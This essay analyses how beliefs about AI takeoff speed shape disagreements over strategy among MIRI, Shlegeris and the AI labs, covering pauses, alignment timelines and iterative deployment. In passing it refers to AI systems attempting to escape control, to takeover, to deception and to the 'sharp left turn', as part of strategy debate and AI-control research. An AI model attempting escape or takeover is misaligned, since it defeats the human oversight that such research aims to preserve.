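*The Problem*, an essay MIRI published in 2025, says that systems with human-level generality are likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. In the discussion that followed, one critic wrote that the essay effectively relied on a very fast takeoff, and that this was part of the reason for disagreeing with its conclusion that people should not build superintelligence for a long time. Shlegeris, who was asked what he would do differently from MIRI, listed several disagreements that he thought followed substantially from takeoff speeds:

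- whether ten years with access to AGI, before anyone built a superintelligence, would give people a reasonable chance of aligning it
- whether changes at AI companies could substantially reduce the risk without much help from governments
- what to ask governments to do, and how to ask for it

He listed other disagreements about MIRI's strategy. He differed with MIRI on how to get things done in the world, and he worried more than MIRI did about the harm Yudkowsky and Soares might do as public intellectuals.

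Shlegeris's account is the best evidence that takeoff still divides people over strategy, because he was explaining his own choices. His work includes trying to catch AIs that attempt to escape and publicizing those attempts, which is useful only if AIs make them before they are powerful enough to succeed. But the ten-year pause is an odd example of a disagreement about speed, because it gives everyone the same ten years. If Yudkowsky would still expect to fail, as Shlegeris believed, he must think the remaining problem is very hard or that people would waste the time. Takeoff could matter indirectly, since someone who expects an abrupt jump may doubt that a human-level AGI would ever be a stable and useful research assistant.

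The commenter who favoured MIRI's strategy thought Shlegeris had slightly misrepresented Yudkowsky, who would probably think the odds noticeably better after such a pause but still expect failure. The commenter warned that researchers might not do what was necessary to stay in control, and that alignment might also need a kind of technical philosophy that AI companies were not pursuing and that AI could only partly do. The commenter put about 60% on alignment needing work of this kind, much of which would have to be done in sequence, and thought even a 15% chance was enough to make an indefinite pause "basically necessary".

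Shlegeris objected to that phrase, arguing that even if there is a 15% chance that alignment needs a very long time, a person may still do the most good by working on the other 85% of cases. Another participant thought it would be natural to accept a thousand years of research, with very careful increases in capability, to avoid extinction. Someone replied that ten years might still be by far the best goal because it was more achievable. By then they were arguing about how long alignment would take and what was politically possible.

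### How much takeoff explains about the labs

The labs' research plans depend on views about takeoff more than their release policies do. DeepMind's plan and OpenAI's 2022 plan both assume fairly continuous progress, and either company would have good reason to change its plan if it came to expect a sudden jump. Anthropic's strategy depends less on takeoff, since the company organised it around how difficult alignment might turn out to be.

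A belief in continuous progress can also lead a company directly to release a model. In the 2020 discussion, a hypothetical company called OpenSoft dismisses MIRI's warning about its new system. The participant who had stressed the importance of MIRI's arguments said they would probably argue, much as OpenSoft did, that if earlier tenfold increases in scale had made only a limited difference to general ability, the next one was extremely unlikely to produce an AI that could take over the world. The participant would have used this argument only to rule out catastrophe, not deception.

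OpenAI justifies iterative deployment partly by its view of takeoff, but there is little evidence that this view caused the practice. OpenAI was releasing models before it cited takeoff, and it would have had commercial reasons to continue whatever it believed. No lab is known to have released a model because of its view of takeoff when it would otherwise have held the model back.

### How much takeoff explains about MIRI

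MIRI's strategy depended more on its takeoff views before 2020 than it does now. Expecting an abrupt takeoff is a good reason to develop theory in advance, and to hope that one careful project will get far enough ahead to act alone. MIRI's current argument for a halt is based on alignment being too hard to solve in the time available, and on enough developers being unwilling to stop voluntarily. It doesn't depend on takeoff being abrupt or on a single project winning.

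Expecting a fast takeoff still makes MIRI more confident that the alternatives to a halt will fail. Soares's sharp left turn is most dangerous if it is sudden, and Collier was probably right that it is hard to be nearly certain of extinction without expecting some abrupt change, even if only in how an AI behaves. If MIRI's staff came to expect a gradual takeoff, they should become less certain, but most would probably still want a halt.

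Yudkowsky and Harms both say their arguments depend little on takeoff speed, though people are not always good judges of what would change their minds. MIRI has not softened its demand after several years of fairly steady progress. This may be because takeoff speed matters little to its strategy, or because Yudkowsky and Soares do not update their beliefs, as Collier complains.
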